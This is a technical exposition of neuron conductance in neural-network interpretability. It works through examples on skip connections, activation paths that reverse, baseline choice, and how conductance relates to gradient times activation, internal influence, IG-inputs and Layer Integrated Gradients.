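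A neuron's conductance is zero if changing its activation never changes the output, because ∂F/∂h is then zero all along the line. It is also zero if changing the input never changes the neuron's activation, because every ∂h/∂xᵢ is then zero. A neuron of this second kind can still matter to the network. If its activation is stuck at 5, it acts as a bias for the layers above, and removing it might change the output a great deal. It gets no conductance because it was just as active at the baseline.

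In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues add a property called partition consistency. It applies when the features fall into separate groups and each group feeds its own group of neurons, as when one part of a network processes a picture and another processes its caption. The total conductance of the picture neurons should then equal the total IG attribution of the picture's pixels. Conductance satisfies this because a pixel has zero conductance through any caption neuron and a word has zero conductance through any picture neuron, so both totals sum the same entries in the table, those for pixels and picture neurons.

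The paper proves that, for bounded, discrete sets of activations, any method with completeness, linearity and insensitivity to neurons that don't affect the output must integrate gradients along a path through the layer's activations, or combine several such integrals. It also proves that a method with one path can't be partition consistent with IG in every network if that path doesn't depend on the layers below. Conductance meets all these requirements, but the paper doesn't prove that it is the only method that does, and calls its result a partial axiomatization.

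### Skip connections and successive layers

The completeness proof assumes that everything that reaches the output passes through the layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues build this assumption into their notation by writing the network as F(x) = g(h(x)), where g receives only the layer's activations.

The neurons inside one block of a residual network do not meet this condition. *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (2017) describes such a network as a chain of blocks, each of which adds its own input to the result it computes:

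block output = block input + f(block input)

The added input travels along a skip connection, which bypasses every neuron in f, so the sum of those neurons' conductances leaves out its credit. For example, let h = max(x − 1/2, 0) be the only neuron in a block and let F = x + 2·h. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The neuron is on for the second half of the line, where the gradient through it is 2, so its conductance is 1, and the remaining 1 comes through the skip connection.

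The gradient splits in the same way. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) shows that the gradient reaching a layer below a skip connection has two terms, one for the skip and one for the route through the skipped layer. The conductance of a neuron in the skipped layer uses only the term for its own route.

One remedy is to measure conductance at the layer just after the addition, where the skip connection and the block have merged. In the example, this layer has a single unit, x + 2·h, with a conductance of 2. Another remedy is to count the values on the skip connection as extra neurons. This keeps the block's share visible, with a conductance of 1 for the skip connection and 1 for h.

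Using more points for the integral doesn't recover the credit that bypasses a block. If the gap between the sum and F(x) − F(x′) stays the same as the number of points grows, part of the computation probably bypasses the chosen neurons.

Conductances from successive layers should not be added together, because each layer that carries the whole computation accounts for the full change in the output. Suppose the example network had another layer with a single neuron k = h1·h2, and the output copied k. The conductance of k would be 1. Adding it to the conductances of h1 and h2, which are 1/4 and 3/4, would give 2, although the output changes by only 1.

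Someone who wants to follow credit through several layers can compute it for a whole route, an extension that Lundstrom and colleagues mention. For the route from feature i through h and then k, the quantity to integrate is

∂F/∂k · ∂k/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ

The sum of these scores over all features and routes counts the change in the output only once. One list can also rank neurons from different layers, as long as the reader remembers that two neurons near the top may get credit for the same part of that change.

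### A neuron that ends where it started

A neuron that has no effect at the input can still get a large conductance score, because conductance depends on the whole line from the baseline to the input. For example, a network might have one feature x and two hidden neurons, u and v. The neuron u copies x. The neuron v rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. The target output is F = u·v, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

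The output is 0 at both ends. At the input v is inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting u to zero changes nothing either, because v already makes the product zero. Gradient times activation also gives both neurons a score of 0. The conductances are different:

Cond(u) = ∫₀¹ v dα = 1/4

Cond(v) = ∫₀^(1/2) α dα − ∫_(1/2)^1 α dα = 1/8 − 3/8 = −1/4

The first integral is the area under the tent. In the second, the gradient with respect to v is u, which equals α, and the minus sign is there because v decreases as x increases past 1/2. The numbers can be derived by splitting the line at its midpoint.

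| Part of the line | Contribution of u | Contribution of v | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x from 1/2 to 1 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| Whole line | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

The neuron v rises while u is small and falls while u is large, so v's fall lowers the output more than its rise raised it.

The negative score is surprising because raising v never lowers u·v when u is positive. The score is negative because v reverses direction along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that hidden-layer activations may reverse even though every input feature moves steadily towards its final value. They also prove that a path with reversals can produce negative attributions for a function that never decreases in any of its variables.

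These scores reflect what happened around x = 1/2, not the network's state at x = 1, so an engineer who wants to know which neurons keep the output at its present value could fairly object to them. The same objection applies to the function with two linear formulas from Srinivas and Fleuret. Suppose two neurons, h1 and h2, copy x1 and x2, so that their conductances equal the IG attributions. The output follows the same formula, 3·h1 + h2, at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4).

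| Input | Conductance of h1 | Conductance of h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking of the two neurons reverses, although the output is three times as sensitive to h1 at all three inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It covers input-feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, where "linear" means that in a model without interactions, a feature gets the same attribution as it would if considered alone. The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of models, without strong extra assumptions about the learning algorithm or the data, people can't count on these attributions to beat random guessing when they infer how the model would behave on changed inputs. IG is one of these methods, and conductance equals IG when a layer copies the input, so conductance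 offers no general guarantee either.

The reply to the objection is that conductance explains how the output changed on the way from the baseline. In the tent network, v did pull the output down. If v had stayed at 1/2 while u kept rising to 1, the output would have ended at 1/2 instead of 0. Scores of zero for both neurons would also add up correctly, but they would hide that two effects cancelled.

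This reply works for questions about the change from the baseline, but conductance still doesn't measure what ablation would do. Conductance and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. Let h = min(2x, 1), k = max(2x − 1, 0) and F = h·k, again with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The neuron h rises only until x = 1/2, and k is zero until then, so the output doesn't respond to h while h is changing. The conductance of h is therefore 0 and that of k is 1, although setting either neuron to zero would take the output from 1 to 0.

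Keeping the contributions from each part of the line separate, as in the table for the tent network, helps detect cancellation. It would not have helped with h, because h contributes zero on every part.

### How the baseline changes the scores

Conductance depends on the baseline, as IG does. In the example network with the input (1, 1), three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | F at the baseline | Conductance of h1 | Conductance of h2 | Sum |
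|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

With the baseline (1, 0), only x2 changes. The first neuron starts at 1/2 instead of 0 and rises half as fast, so it gets half as much credit as before. With the baseline (0, 1), only x1 changes. The second neuron doesn't depend on x1, so it stays fully on and gets no credit. The first two baselines give different scores even though the output is 0 at both.

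An input feature that equals its baseline value has zero conductance through every neuron. With a black baseline, this applies to the black pixels of a blackbird, an example from Lundstrom and colleagues. A neuron that detects the bird's dark outline against a bright sky can still have a large total conductance, but all of it comes from the sky. An engineer who looked only at the neuron's pixel map might conclude that it detects sky.

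The inputs between the baseline and the actual input may also be unlike any real data. Sarpong and Commey note that a line from a zero baseline can start outside the range of the data, where training places no constraint on the model's gradients. Conductance still includes the neurons' behavior there. If the tent network had been trained only on values of x near 0 and 1, the peak of v at x = 1/2 would depend on how the network happened to interpolate between them, and so would both conductances.

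This problem is worse for text than for images. A photograph at half brightness still looks like a photograph, but a point halfway between a word's embedding and zero usually corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero embedding isn't a valid input either. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. This supports using zero as an endpoint but doesn't show that the network behaves sensibly at the points in between.

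An alternative is to change the path. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of IG that starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Conductance extends to such paths if the fixed factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is replaced by the feature's rate of change along the path, which goes inside the integral. A layer's scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′), because that total depends only on the endpoints, but each neuron's share may differ.

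Another alternative is to average the scores over many baselines, such as training examples. The conductances of a layer then add up to F(x) minus the average output at the baselines. Black pixels can get credit, since most baseline images are not black in the same places. The baselines are also real images, but the points between a baseline and the input are blends of two photographs, which a classifier is unlikely to have seen in training.

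## When conductance and gradient times activation agree

The formula for total conductance contains the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to every input feature. In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that these derivatives combine into the rate at which the activation changes as the input moves away from the baseline. Their version of the formula also makes the relation to gradient times activation easy to see.

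### Total conductance along the activation path

The derivation starts from the definition:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ dα

The symbol xᵢ has two meanings here. In front of the integral it is the feature's final value, while in ∂h/∂xᵢ it is the feature's value at the current point on the line, x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Call this moving value xᵢ(α). Its derivative with respect to α is xᵢ − x′ᵢ everywhere on the line, so dxᵢ/dα can replace the factor in front and move inside the integral:

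Cond(h) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα dα

The sum can move inside as well. Since ∂F/∂h is the same for every feature, it comes out of the sum:

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · (Σᵢ ∂h/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα) dα

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the rate at which h changes as α increases:

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · dh/dα dα = ∫ ∂F/∂h dh

In other words, total conductance multiplies each small change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that moment and adds up the products.

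As α goes from 0 to 1, a layer's activations trace a curve called the activation path. Total conductance is therefore Integrated Gradients (IG) applied to the hidden layer along this curve, whereas ordinary IG follows a straight line through the input features. Replacing the curve with a straight line between its endpoints defines another measure, which generally gives different scores.

The example network has two hidden neurons, so its activation path can be plotted in two dimensions. With h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0) and then in a straight line to (1, 1). The gradient of the output with respect to h1 is h2, so the conductance of h1 is the area under the path, a triangle with area 1/4. The conductance of h2 is the area between the path and the vertical axis, which is 3/4. The two areas fill the unit square, so they sum to the network's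 output of 1.

For a layer of 12,288 neurons and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the original definition needs about 1.85 billion derivatives at every point on the line. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to many others, so computing all 1.85 billion takes a separate pass for each neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation test to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly.

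The path form needs only the layer's activations, from the forward pass, and ∂F/∂h for the whole layer, from one backward pass. But it gives only a total for each neuron, because the chain rule step sums over the input features. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this a significant disadvantage in the 2019 version of their paper, since they use the scores for individual pixels to interpret what a neuron does.

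Lundstrom and colleagues found a way to recover some of that detail. To score each neuron's contribution for one region of an image, they slightly change only the pixels in that region at each point on the line, measure how much every activation changes, and multiply the changes by the gradients. This takes only one extra forward pass per point for the whole layer. They advise using enough points that a neuron's scores for the region and for the rest of the image add up to its total conductance.

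### When the path turns back

A neuron's activation can reverse direction along the path, as Lundstrom and colleagues noted and as happens in the tent network. In the path form, dh/dα is negative while the activation falls. If the activation rises and then returns to its starting value, the contributions from the rise and the fall cancel when the gradient is the same during both, but leave a nonzero score when it differs.

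Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a) says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They derive it from completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation works only for paths without reversals, so it doesn't carry over to hidden neurons, whose paths can reverse.

Changing the tent network's output to F = u − 4·u·v, while keeping u = x and the tent-shaped v, gives a concrete failure (this example is original to this text). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The conductance of u is 0 because its gradient, 1 − 4v, averages to zero along the path. The neuron v gets the entire 1, even though its activation is 0 at both ends. Gradient times activation gives 1 to u and 0 to v, as one would expect when only u differs between the two ends.

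### One step, four steps and the exact value

Software replaces the integral with a sum. Shrikumar and colleagues divide the line from baseline to input into n equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each:

Cond(h) ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂h at point k) · (h at point k − h at point k−1)

Here k runs from 1 to n, point 0 is the baseline, and point n is the input. Captum also sums products of gradients and activation changes, using its own set of points.

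With n = 1 there is a single step from baseline to input, and the sum becomes

(h(x) − h(x′)) · ∂F/∂h

with the gradient taken at the input. This is the variant of gradient times activation that subtracts a reference activation. When the neuron's activation at the baseline is zero, it is gradient times activation itself, which is therefore the coarsest possible approximation of total conductance. Sarpong and Commey state the same relation for input features: gradient times input is the one-step approximation of IG with a zero baseline.

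The sums for the example network show how the two measures are connected.

| Steps | Gradient taken at | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | end of each step | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 4 | start of each step | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 20 | end of each step | 0.275 | 0.775 | 1.05 |
| Exact | | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

For h1 with four steps, the activation rises by 0.25 each time, and the gradients at the ends of the steps are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The sum is 0.25 · 1.5 = 0.375. The gradients at the starts of the steps are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, which gives 0.125. Because both gradients grow along the path, end-of-step gradients overestimate here and start-of-step gradients underestimate. The average of the two four-step sums is exact here because the gradients change at a constant rate within each step.

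The two neurons score the same with one step, but h2 scores much higher with four. The relation between one-step conductance and gradient times activation also depends on whether the gradient is taken at the start or end of the step. Both gradients are zero at the baseline, so taking them at the start would give both neurons a score of 0.

Subtracting the integral from the product gives an exact formula for the disagreement (derived for this text):

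h · ∂F/∂h − Cond(h) = h(x′) · ∂F/∂h + ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h − ∂F/∂h at α) · dh/dα dα

∂F/∂h without "at α" means the gradient at the input. The first term on the right is credit for activation already present at the baseline. The second term arises when the gradient changes along the path. In the example network the baseline activations are zero, so the entire difference between the two methods, 3/4 for h1 and 1/4 for h2, comes from the second term.

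### Exact agreement in networks without biases

Both terms vanish for a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is all zeros and the target output is a class score before the softmax. Every hidden neuron's total conductance then equals its gradient times activation. Hesse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for input features, and the extension to hidden neurons is this report's own derivation.

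At a point on the line, the input is α·x. Each weighted sum in the first layer is α times its value at the actual input, since there are no biases. ReLUs preserve this factor, and so do all later layers. Each activation is therefore α·h(x), which rises at the constant rate h(x) as α increases.

Every weighted sum also keeps its sign as α changes, so a ReLU that is on at the input is on all along the line, and one that is off stays off. The output depends on the layer's activations through the same linear formula the whole way, which makes ∂F/∂h constant. Putting the constant rate and the constant gradient into the path form gives

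Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · h(x) dα = h · ∂F/∂h

At the baseline itself every ReLU receives zero and the gradient may be undefined, but a single point doesn't affect an integral.

For example, let h1 = max(2·x1 + x2, 0), h2 = max(x2, 0) and F = max(h1 − h2, 0). At the input (1, 1), the activations are 3 and 1, and both methods give scores of 3 and −1. Ablating h1 lowers F by only 2, so both methods overestimate its effect. Agreement between them is therefore no evidence that either predicts ablation correctly.

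The proof relies only on how activations scale, so it covers more than plain ReLU layers. Hesse and colleagues list leaky ReLUs, average pooling and max pooling among the operations that preserve the factor α, and they treat skip connections as ordinary matrix multiplications. If a skip connection goes around the layer, the two scores still agree for each neuron, but neither set of scores sums to the output.

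Gradient times input scores add up to the output of a bias-free ReLU network, even though such a network is generally not linear. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict when they write that gradient times input is complete only when the function is linear.

A bias-free classifier also gives the same class at every brightness, because dimming the picture multiplies all the class scores by the same factor. Hesse and colleagues tested this by multiplying ImageNet pictures by factors below 1. Accuracy dropped sharply for an ordinary AlexNet, an early image classifier, but stayed the same for the version without biases. The score of such a network rises in a straight line from a zero baseline, so it can't saturate. The saturation and overshoot examples from Dhamdhere and colleagues both depend on an added constant.

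The agreement also depends on the zero baseline. In the network above, the baseline (0, 1) gives activations of 1 and 1 and an output of 0. Between this baseline and the input (1, 1), only h1 changes, from 1 to 3, so the conductances are 2 and 0, while gradient times activation still gives 3 and −1. The zero baseline refers to the values that enter the network after any preprocessing. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour from every image, the zero baseline is an image of that average colour rather than a black one.

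The two measures also agree when the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, plus a constant, and the activations are zero at the baseline. Each neuron's gradient is then its weight, so the shape of the activation path makes no difference. This covers the last hidden layer of many classifiers, even when the layers below have biases. If a neuron's activation at the baseline isn't zero, its two scores differ by its weight times that activation. For the negation neuron in the film-review classifier, the difference is 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

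### How biases break the agreement

Biases in or below the layer can leave a neuron active at the baseline, which makes the first term of the disagreement non-zero. Biases above the layer affect the disagreement through the second term, and only if a ReLU switches on or off along the path. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) proves that biases contribute a constant amount to a ReLU network's score until the input enters a region where the network computes a different linear function.

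In the earlier example F = max(h1 + 2·h2 − 1, 0), the two measures differed because the ReLU switched on a third of the way along the path. If the bias is +1 instead of −1, the ReLU is on from the start, so the gradients never change and both measures give 1 for h1 and 2 for h2. These scores add up to 3, which equals the rise in the output from 1 to 4.

To measure how much biases matter in real networks, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases and compared gradient times input with IG from a zero baseline. The table gives the average relative difference between the two attributions and the top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images whose correct class was among the five with the highest scores.

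| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Without biases, the two methods differ only slightly, because the integral is approximated with a sum. With biases, they give very different results. Hesse and colleagues measured these differences for input features, not hidden neurons. The gap may be smaller for hidden neurons, since the part of a network above a hidden layer has fewer biases.

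An experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues suggests that the gap can be small in practice. They used conductance and the variant of gradient times activation that subtracts baseline activations to predict what happens when neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier return to their baseline activations. The average errors were 458.5 for conductance and 457.3 for the variant in the first convolutional layer, and 255.7 and 255.3 in the second. Similar errors don't prove that the scores were similar, since each error came from a sum over many neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere and advise against the simpler score in most cases because of saturation.

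### Softmax, normalisation and products

The softmax makes the two methods disagree because its slope depends on its input scores. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the score for one is a neuron's activation h, and the score for the other is always 0. As h rises from 0 to 4, the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.982. The conductance of h for that probability is the difference, 0.482. At h = 4 the slope is only 0.018, so gradient times activation gives 0.07. If the target output is instead the first class's score before the softmax, both methods give 4.

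Shrikumar and colleagues used scores before the softmax for this reason. They also subtracted a neuron's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, because a neuron that raises every score equally doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting an average is a linear operation, so the two methods still agree.

After training, batch normalisation disturbs the agreement only through the biases it adds. Layer normalisation affects it differently. It subtracts the mean of the current activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the activations leaves its output unchanged.

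A simplified example, constructed for this text, has two neurons and the output F = h1/(h1 + h2 + c), where c is a tiny constant like those real normalisation layers include to prevent division by zero. With activations of 3 and 1, the output is about 0.75, but gradient times activation gives scores of about 0.19 and −0.19, which add up to almost zero. The scores cancel because scaling both activations by the same factor barely changes the output.

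Conductance has a different problem in this example. If both activations rise from zero in proportion to each other, nearly all of the change in the output happens close to the baseline, where the sum is about the size of c.

| c | Conductance of h1 | Conductance of h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.69 | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 2.55 | −1.80 | 0.75 |

The total is right in both rows, but the individual scores depend on a constant that has almost no effect on the output. These scores keep growing as c shrinks. A baseline at which the normalisation layer receives ordinary values avoids this problem, though the two measures will still generally disagree.

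Multiplying neurons' activations together breaks the agreement even without biases. When F = h1·h2 and both activations rise from zero in proportion to each other, each neuron's conductance is half its gradient times activation score. This is the factor 1/k from Hesse and colleagues, with k = 2.

In the example network, halving the gradient times activation scores gives 1/2 and 1/2, but the conductances are 1/4 and 3/4. Because of its bias of −1, h2 becomes active later than h1, so the two activations don't rise in proportion. Without this bias, h2 would be 2·x2 and the output would be 2. Gradient times activation would then give each neuron 2 and conductance would give each 1, so halving would be correct.

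### Before or after the activation function

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum and a = φ(z) its activation, where φ is the activation function. Programs can read out either z or a, and the choice affects conductance and gradient times activation differently. The comparison below is our own derivation.

By the chain rule, the gradient before the function is ∂F/∂z = ∂F/∂a · φ′(z). A small change dz in the weighted sum changes the activation by da = φ′(z) dz. Therefore

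∂F/∂z dz = ∂F/∂a · φ′(z) dz = ∂F/∂a da

The two integrals add up identical contributions, so total conductance is the same before and after φ. This holds for any smooth function applied to each neuron separately, and for a ReLU as long as z doesn't stay at exactly zero over part of the path.

Gradient times activation is z · φ′(z) · ∂F/∂a when computed before the activation function φ and φ(z) · ∂F/∂a when computed after it. The two are equal for every gradient only if z · φ′(z) = φ(z). This is true of ReLU and leaky ReLU, which pass through the origin and are linear on each side of it, but not of a sigmoid. At z = 0 a sigmoid outputs 0.5, so the product is zero before the sigmoid and 0.5 · ∂F/∂a after it.

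The table gives two cases in which the output is simply the sigmoid's activation.

| z at baseline | z at input | Product before | Product after | Conductance on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Subtracting the baseline value from the activation doesn't remove the difference. With the subtraction, the first row gives 0.50 before the sigmoid and 0.38 after it, and the second row gives 0.21 and 0.38. The values after the sigmoid match conductance, but only because the output here is linear in the activation.

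Conductance is invariant when its integral is computed exactly, but an approximation by a sum with few steps may not be. In the example network, the weighted sum inside h2 goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A single step using the gradient at the input gives 1 · 2 = 2 before the ReLU and 1 · 1 = 1 after it, although the exact conductance is 3/4 in both places.

An example from the 2019 paper by Dhamdhere and colleagues shows how arbitrary gradient times activation can be. The first hidden neuron computes y1 = x1ᵖ for some positive power p, the second computes y2 = x2, and the output is y1^(1/p) · y2. The upper part of the network undoes the power, so the output is x1·x2 for every p. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the conductance of y1 is always 1/2, but gradient times activation gives 1/p, which is 1 for p = 1, 1/2 for p = 2 and 1/10 for p = 10.

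## Measures that are easily confused with conductance

Like conductance, several other scores use the gradient of the target output with respect to a neuron, a path from a baseline, and the change in the neuron's activation. Their formulas look alike and some share a name, but they measure different things. Most of them give different values on the example network. In that network, each neuron's gradient is the other neuron's activation. On the line from baseline to input, h1 = α and h2 = max(2α − 1, 0), and their total conductances are 1/4 and 3/4 respectively.

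### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined the internal influence of a neuron as its average gradient over a set of inputs:

influence of h = average of ∂F/∂h over the inputs in P

The user makes three choices:

- The slice is the place where the network divides into a lower part, which computes the activations, and an upper part, which computes the output from them. Usually it is a layer.
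- The quantity of interest is the number to explain. It can be the score for "cat", or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" if the question is how the network tells the two apart.
- The distribution of interest, P, is the set of inputs to average over, with their weights. If P is a single image, the influence is just the gradient at that image. If P is all images of cats, the influence describes what matters for the class in general.

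P can also be the straight line from a baseline to the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with this version, and Captum implements it under the name "Internal Influence". In the example network it gives

influence of h1 = ∫ max(2α − 1, 0) dα = 1/4

influence of h2 = ∫ α dα = 1/2

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second neuron gets credit from the first half of the line too, where it is off. Its gradient there is α, because the output would rise if something switched the neuron on.

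Internal influence doesn't depend on whether the neuron's activation changed. With the baseline (0, 1), h2 stays at 1 along the line, so its conductance is 0, but its internal influence is 3/4, the average of h1 as h1 goes from 1/2 to 1.

Leino and colleagues prove that their definition is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms. The proof for input features uses three. First, a feature's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. Second, if two models have the same gradient for a feature at every input in P, the feature has the same influence in both. Third, the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences. By the first two axioms, the influence at a single input is the gradient there, because a linear model with the same gradient must give the same influence. By the third, the influence over P is the average of these gradients. Two further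 axioms extend the result to hidden neurons.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the first axiom, which defines influence as a rate, the change in output per unit of change in the feature. Measuring a feature's share of the output would require a different axiom, under which a feature in a linear model gets its coefficient times its change.

The second axiom, which has a more practical purpose, makes the measure depend only on the model's behaviour on inputs in P. Leino and colleagues want this because a network's behaviour far from its data is unpredictable. An average over real photographs therefore avoids the half-dimmed or blended images that conductance uses, but the straight-line version of the measure does not.

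Leino and colleagues also tested whether influential neurons are enough to recognise a class. They used the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, an image classifier. They kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class and set the others to zero. The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises, for five randomly chosen classes.

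| Class | Whole network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The reported results are the best from many combinations of how many neurons to keep, which favors the reduced networks in the comparison with the whole one. Neurons chosen by activation had the same advantage but did worse in every class than neurons chosen by influence. The experiment supports influence over raw activation, but it did not include conductance or gradient times activation.

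### The sign and scale of internal influence

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a neuron computes y = −x and the output copies it. The output falls from 0 to −1 between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is 1 everywhere, so the internal influence is +1, while the conductance is −1. Since y is the only neuron in its layer, they consider it highly undesirable for its score to have the opposite sign from the output.

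A ReLU can't output −1, but the same disagreement arises when a ReLU neuron switches off. If y = max(1 − x, 0) and the output copies y, the neuron goes from 1 to 0 and so does the output. Its influence is again +1 and its conductance −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues report wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

Whether +1 is wrong depends on the question. The output would rise if y rose, so +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity. Leino and colleagues distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a neuron, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to the neuron. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to a change in the output. They note that even in cooperative game theory, where the idea of dividing credit comes from, some established measures of a player's power don't add up to the total.

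This is a fair reply, because internal influence was never meant to divide up the output. But a user who reads a positive influence as "this neuron raised the score" is mistaken, because whether the neuron raised the score also depends on which way its activation moved.

Internal influence also ignores the scale of the activations, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, and distinguishing influence from attribution doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a programmer multiplies h1 by 10 in the example network and divides by 10 in the next layer. The network computes the same function, but the neuron's internal influence falls from 1/4 to 1/40, because one unit of its activation now changes the output by a tenth as much. Conductance and gradient times activation stay the same, since the activation is ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller. A ranking by internal influence can therefore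 depend on the scale of each neuron's activation, which is arbitrary in a plain ReLU network.

### The average gradient times the change in activation

An obvious repair is to multiply the internal influence on the straight line by the change in the neuron's activation:

(h(x) − h(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h dα

This restores the sign in the examples above and removes the dependence on units. It also looks much like Integrated Gradients (IG). In the example network, both activations rise by exactly 1, so the scores equal the internal influences, 1/4 and 1/2. They add up to 3/4, but the output rises by 1.

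The missing quarter comes from h2. Its gradient averages 1/2 over the whole line but 3/4 over the second half, the only part where its value changes. Conductance uses the gradients only from where the neuron's value changes, while the formula above weights the whole line equally. The two measures agree for h1 because h1 rises at a constant rate.

In general, the difference between them is a covariance:

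Cond(h) = (average gradient) · (change in h) + covariance of ∂F/∂h and dh/dα

The covariance over α between 0 and 1 is positive when the neuron rises fastest where the output is most sensitive to it, and zero when either the gradient or the rate of change is constant. For h2 it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

Input features don't have this problem because they all change at a constant rate along a straight-line path. A hidden neuron's activation usually speeds up, slows down or reverses. In the tent network, an extreme case, neuron v's activation rises and then returns to zero, so its net change and its score are both zero, while its conductance is −1/4. The other neuron, u, scores 1/4 by both measures, so the averaged scores add up to 1/4 even though the output doesn't change.

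This score is common in work on language models and is the basis of a method called EAP-IG. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it IG-inputs and describe it as conductance with a misspecified path integral. They consider it a reasonable approximation of conductance when the neuron's activation changes at a fairly steady rate along the path. They also regret that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution leave out conductance, which they call arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network.

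Conductance and IG-inputs are easy to confuse, even for people who know the difference. In one line of their derivation of conductance, Arora and colleagues write the moving activation as y′ + α(y − y′). Read literally, this makes the activation change at a constant rate and turns the formula into IG-inputs. Their sum for computing conductance is correct because it uses the actual change at each step. Their sum for IG-inputs should be an average but isn't divided by the number of steps, so code based on it needs to add that division.

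### Layer Integrated Gradients

Layer Integrated Gradients treats the activations of a layer as the inputs of a smaller network and applies ordinary IG to that network. Captum defines it as the integral of gradients along a straight line from the layer's activations at the baseline to its activations at the input. With β for the position on this line, the score is

(h(x) − h(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h dβ

This formula looks identical to the previous one, but the gradients are taken along a different path. Layer Integrated Gradients moves the activations themselves in a straight line, whereas the averaged gradient moves the input in a straight line and the lower layers determine the activations.

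Captum's implementation runs the network on the baseline and on the input and records the layer's activations both times. It then runs the network again for each interpolated point on the line between these two sets of activations, replacing the layer's output with the interpolated values, and collects the gradients.

In the example network, the line goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both activations equal β. Each gradient is also β, which averages 1/2 along the line, so both scores are 1/2. In the earlier plot, this measure divides the unit square along the diagonal instead of along the activation path.

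Conductance and Layer Integrated Gradients both produce scores that add up to the change in the output. Lundstrom and colleagues note that, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals, this holds for every method that integrates gradients along a path, even if the path reverses. The averaged gradient is not such a method, because it combines gradients from one path with a constant rate of movement that the neurons did not have.

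Layer Integrated Gradients is therefore complete, but its straight line through the layer's activations can include values that the layer never takes as the input moves from baseline to actual input. Halfway along this line, the example network's layer is set to (1/2, 1/2), while the input halfway between baseline and actual input produces (1/2, 0). Another input, (1/4, 3/4), does produce (1/2, 1/2), but in other networks the line can include activations that no input produces.

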